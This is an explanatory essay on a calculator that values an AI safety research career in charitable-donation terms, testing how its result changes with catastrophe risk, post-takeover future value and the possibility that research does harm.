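The figure of 1.7 researcher-years allows for inexperience and assumes a career of only 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrives. The figure of 90 billion people includes future generations. It is discounted for the chance that something else ends humanity, and it assumes a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is permanent.

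Hazem values the career at $13.6 million in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. Matching that value would take donations of $5.1 million a year, because advanced AI might soon make such donations unnecessary or kill the people they had saved. The $13.6 million is equivalent to saving 3,400 lives, which implies that the researcher raises P by about one part in 26 million.

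With the listed inputs, applying the 5% per doubling to one extra researcher gives only about half of that. The calculator may use an average share of the whole field's work for the researcher, as the other estimates do.

Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but in May 2026 one of its members pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. Using 25% raises the career's value to about $450 million. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The arrival date of general AI matters just as much, because Hazem's researcher graduates in May 2029 and the career is worth nothing on this model if general AI arrives before then.

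The calculator also assumes that safety work never does harm. Yudkowsky comments that all the difficulty lies in having a positive effect, since useless work distracts people and exaggerated progress gives them false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thinks much past research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Hazem considers a 10% chance that the work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would remove a fifth of the career's value, and a 45% chance would remove nine tenths.

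### Putting K and T into one estimate

Hazem counts each future life as worth as much as a child's life saved today, and a catastrophe as worth nothing. To see how much this matters, suppose the $13.6 million describes the best achievable future, with K at 1. The table also uses K values of 0.27 and 0.068, which are Taylor's and MacAskill's guesses for 2035 in Forethought's note on timelines. In the last three rows, a future with takeover is worth half as much as one without.

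| K | T | Value of the career | Yearly donations needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $13.6 million | $5.1 million |
| 0.27 | 0 | $3.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 0.068 | 0 | $0.92 million | $0.35 million |
| 1 | 0.5 | $6.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 0.27 | 0.135 | $1.8 million | $0.69 million |
| 0.068 | 0.034 | $0.46 million | $0.17 million |

Safety research is worth more than donating in all six rows for someone who could give $20,000 a year, but in only three for a successful founder who could give $1 million a year. Hazem's advice therefore holds for most people, but it may not hold for Hazem, because his alternative was to become such a founder.

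Even the advice to ordinary donors no longer holds if enough inputs are low at once. Hazem reports that more sceptical assumptions about the effect of research reduce the yearly figure to $1 million. With K at its lowest value and T at half of K, the figure falls further to $34,000, which a well-paid professional could give.

The risk of catastrophe matters about as much as K and T combined. Moving from the first row to the last divides the career's value by 29, while raising the risk from 0.75% to 25% multiplies it by 33. Making both changes gives about $15 million, close to Hazem's starting figure. But the two changes may not be independent, because worlds with a 25% risk may also have worse futures than worlds with a 0.75% risk.

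A person doesn't need to settle on a value for K to work out where their decision would change. Someone able to give $500,000 a year should prefer research if K − T is above about 0.1. With Taylor's K, the difference is above that threshold even if T is half of K, but MacAskill's K is too low even if T is zero.

These figures are a sensitivity test, not a corrected estimate. The best achievable future could contain far more than 90 billion ordinary lives if people settled other galaxies, and even 6.8% of such a future could be worth much more than Hazem's total. Anyone who thinks 90 billion ordinary lives fairly describes the average future without takeover has already accounted for K, so multiplying by K would count it twice.

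The value also has a minimum, because part of it comes from saving people alive now. They account for roughly $1.3 million of the $13.6 million, if a catastrophe would kill them all and they would otherwise live normal lives. That amount stays the same even if distant galaxies are never used well.

### When K cancels

K and T cancel out when we compare two projects that save the same worlds, so all six rows of the table would rank two ways of detecting deceptive models in the same order.

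K can cancel out even when choosing one option means that people die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 0.75% of the world's population each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, delaying superintelligence by a year deprives those people of the very long lives they might have had. If P is 0.9, the delay raises life expectancy only if it increases P by at least about 0.7 percentage points. This threshold is the same whether success would bring 1,400 years of life or 700, because the same number applies to the people who die during the delay and the people the delay saves.

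Comparisons between causes are harder. Hazem suggests reusing the calculator for pandemics and nuclear war by changing the inputs for the risk, the effect of research and the person's contribution. This works only if preventing each disaster would gain the same amount. If a takeover would leave half of K and a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nothing, a percentage point of pandemic risk is worth twice as much as a percentage point of takeover risk. A high absolute value for safety work doesn't settle the choice between causes either. One commenter on the 2022 estimate pointed out that much of its value came from the size of the future, which is also at stake in work on biosecurity or AI policy.

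K also stays in the calculation when the harm falls outside the future being saved. Suppose a safety rule raises P by 0.001 percentage points but delays a new medicine, and 200,000 people die as a result. With Hazem's 90 billion people at stake, the rule saves the equivalent of 900,000 lives if K is 1 and 243,000 if K is 0.27, but only 61,000 if K is 0.068. Two regulators who agreed about the deaths and the drop in risk could still disagree about the rule because one expected a better future than the other.
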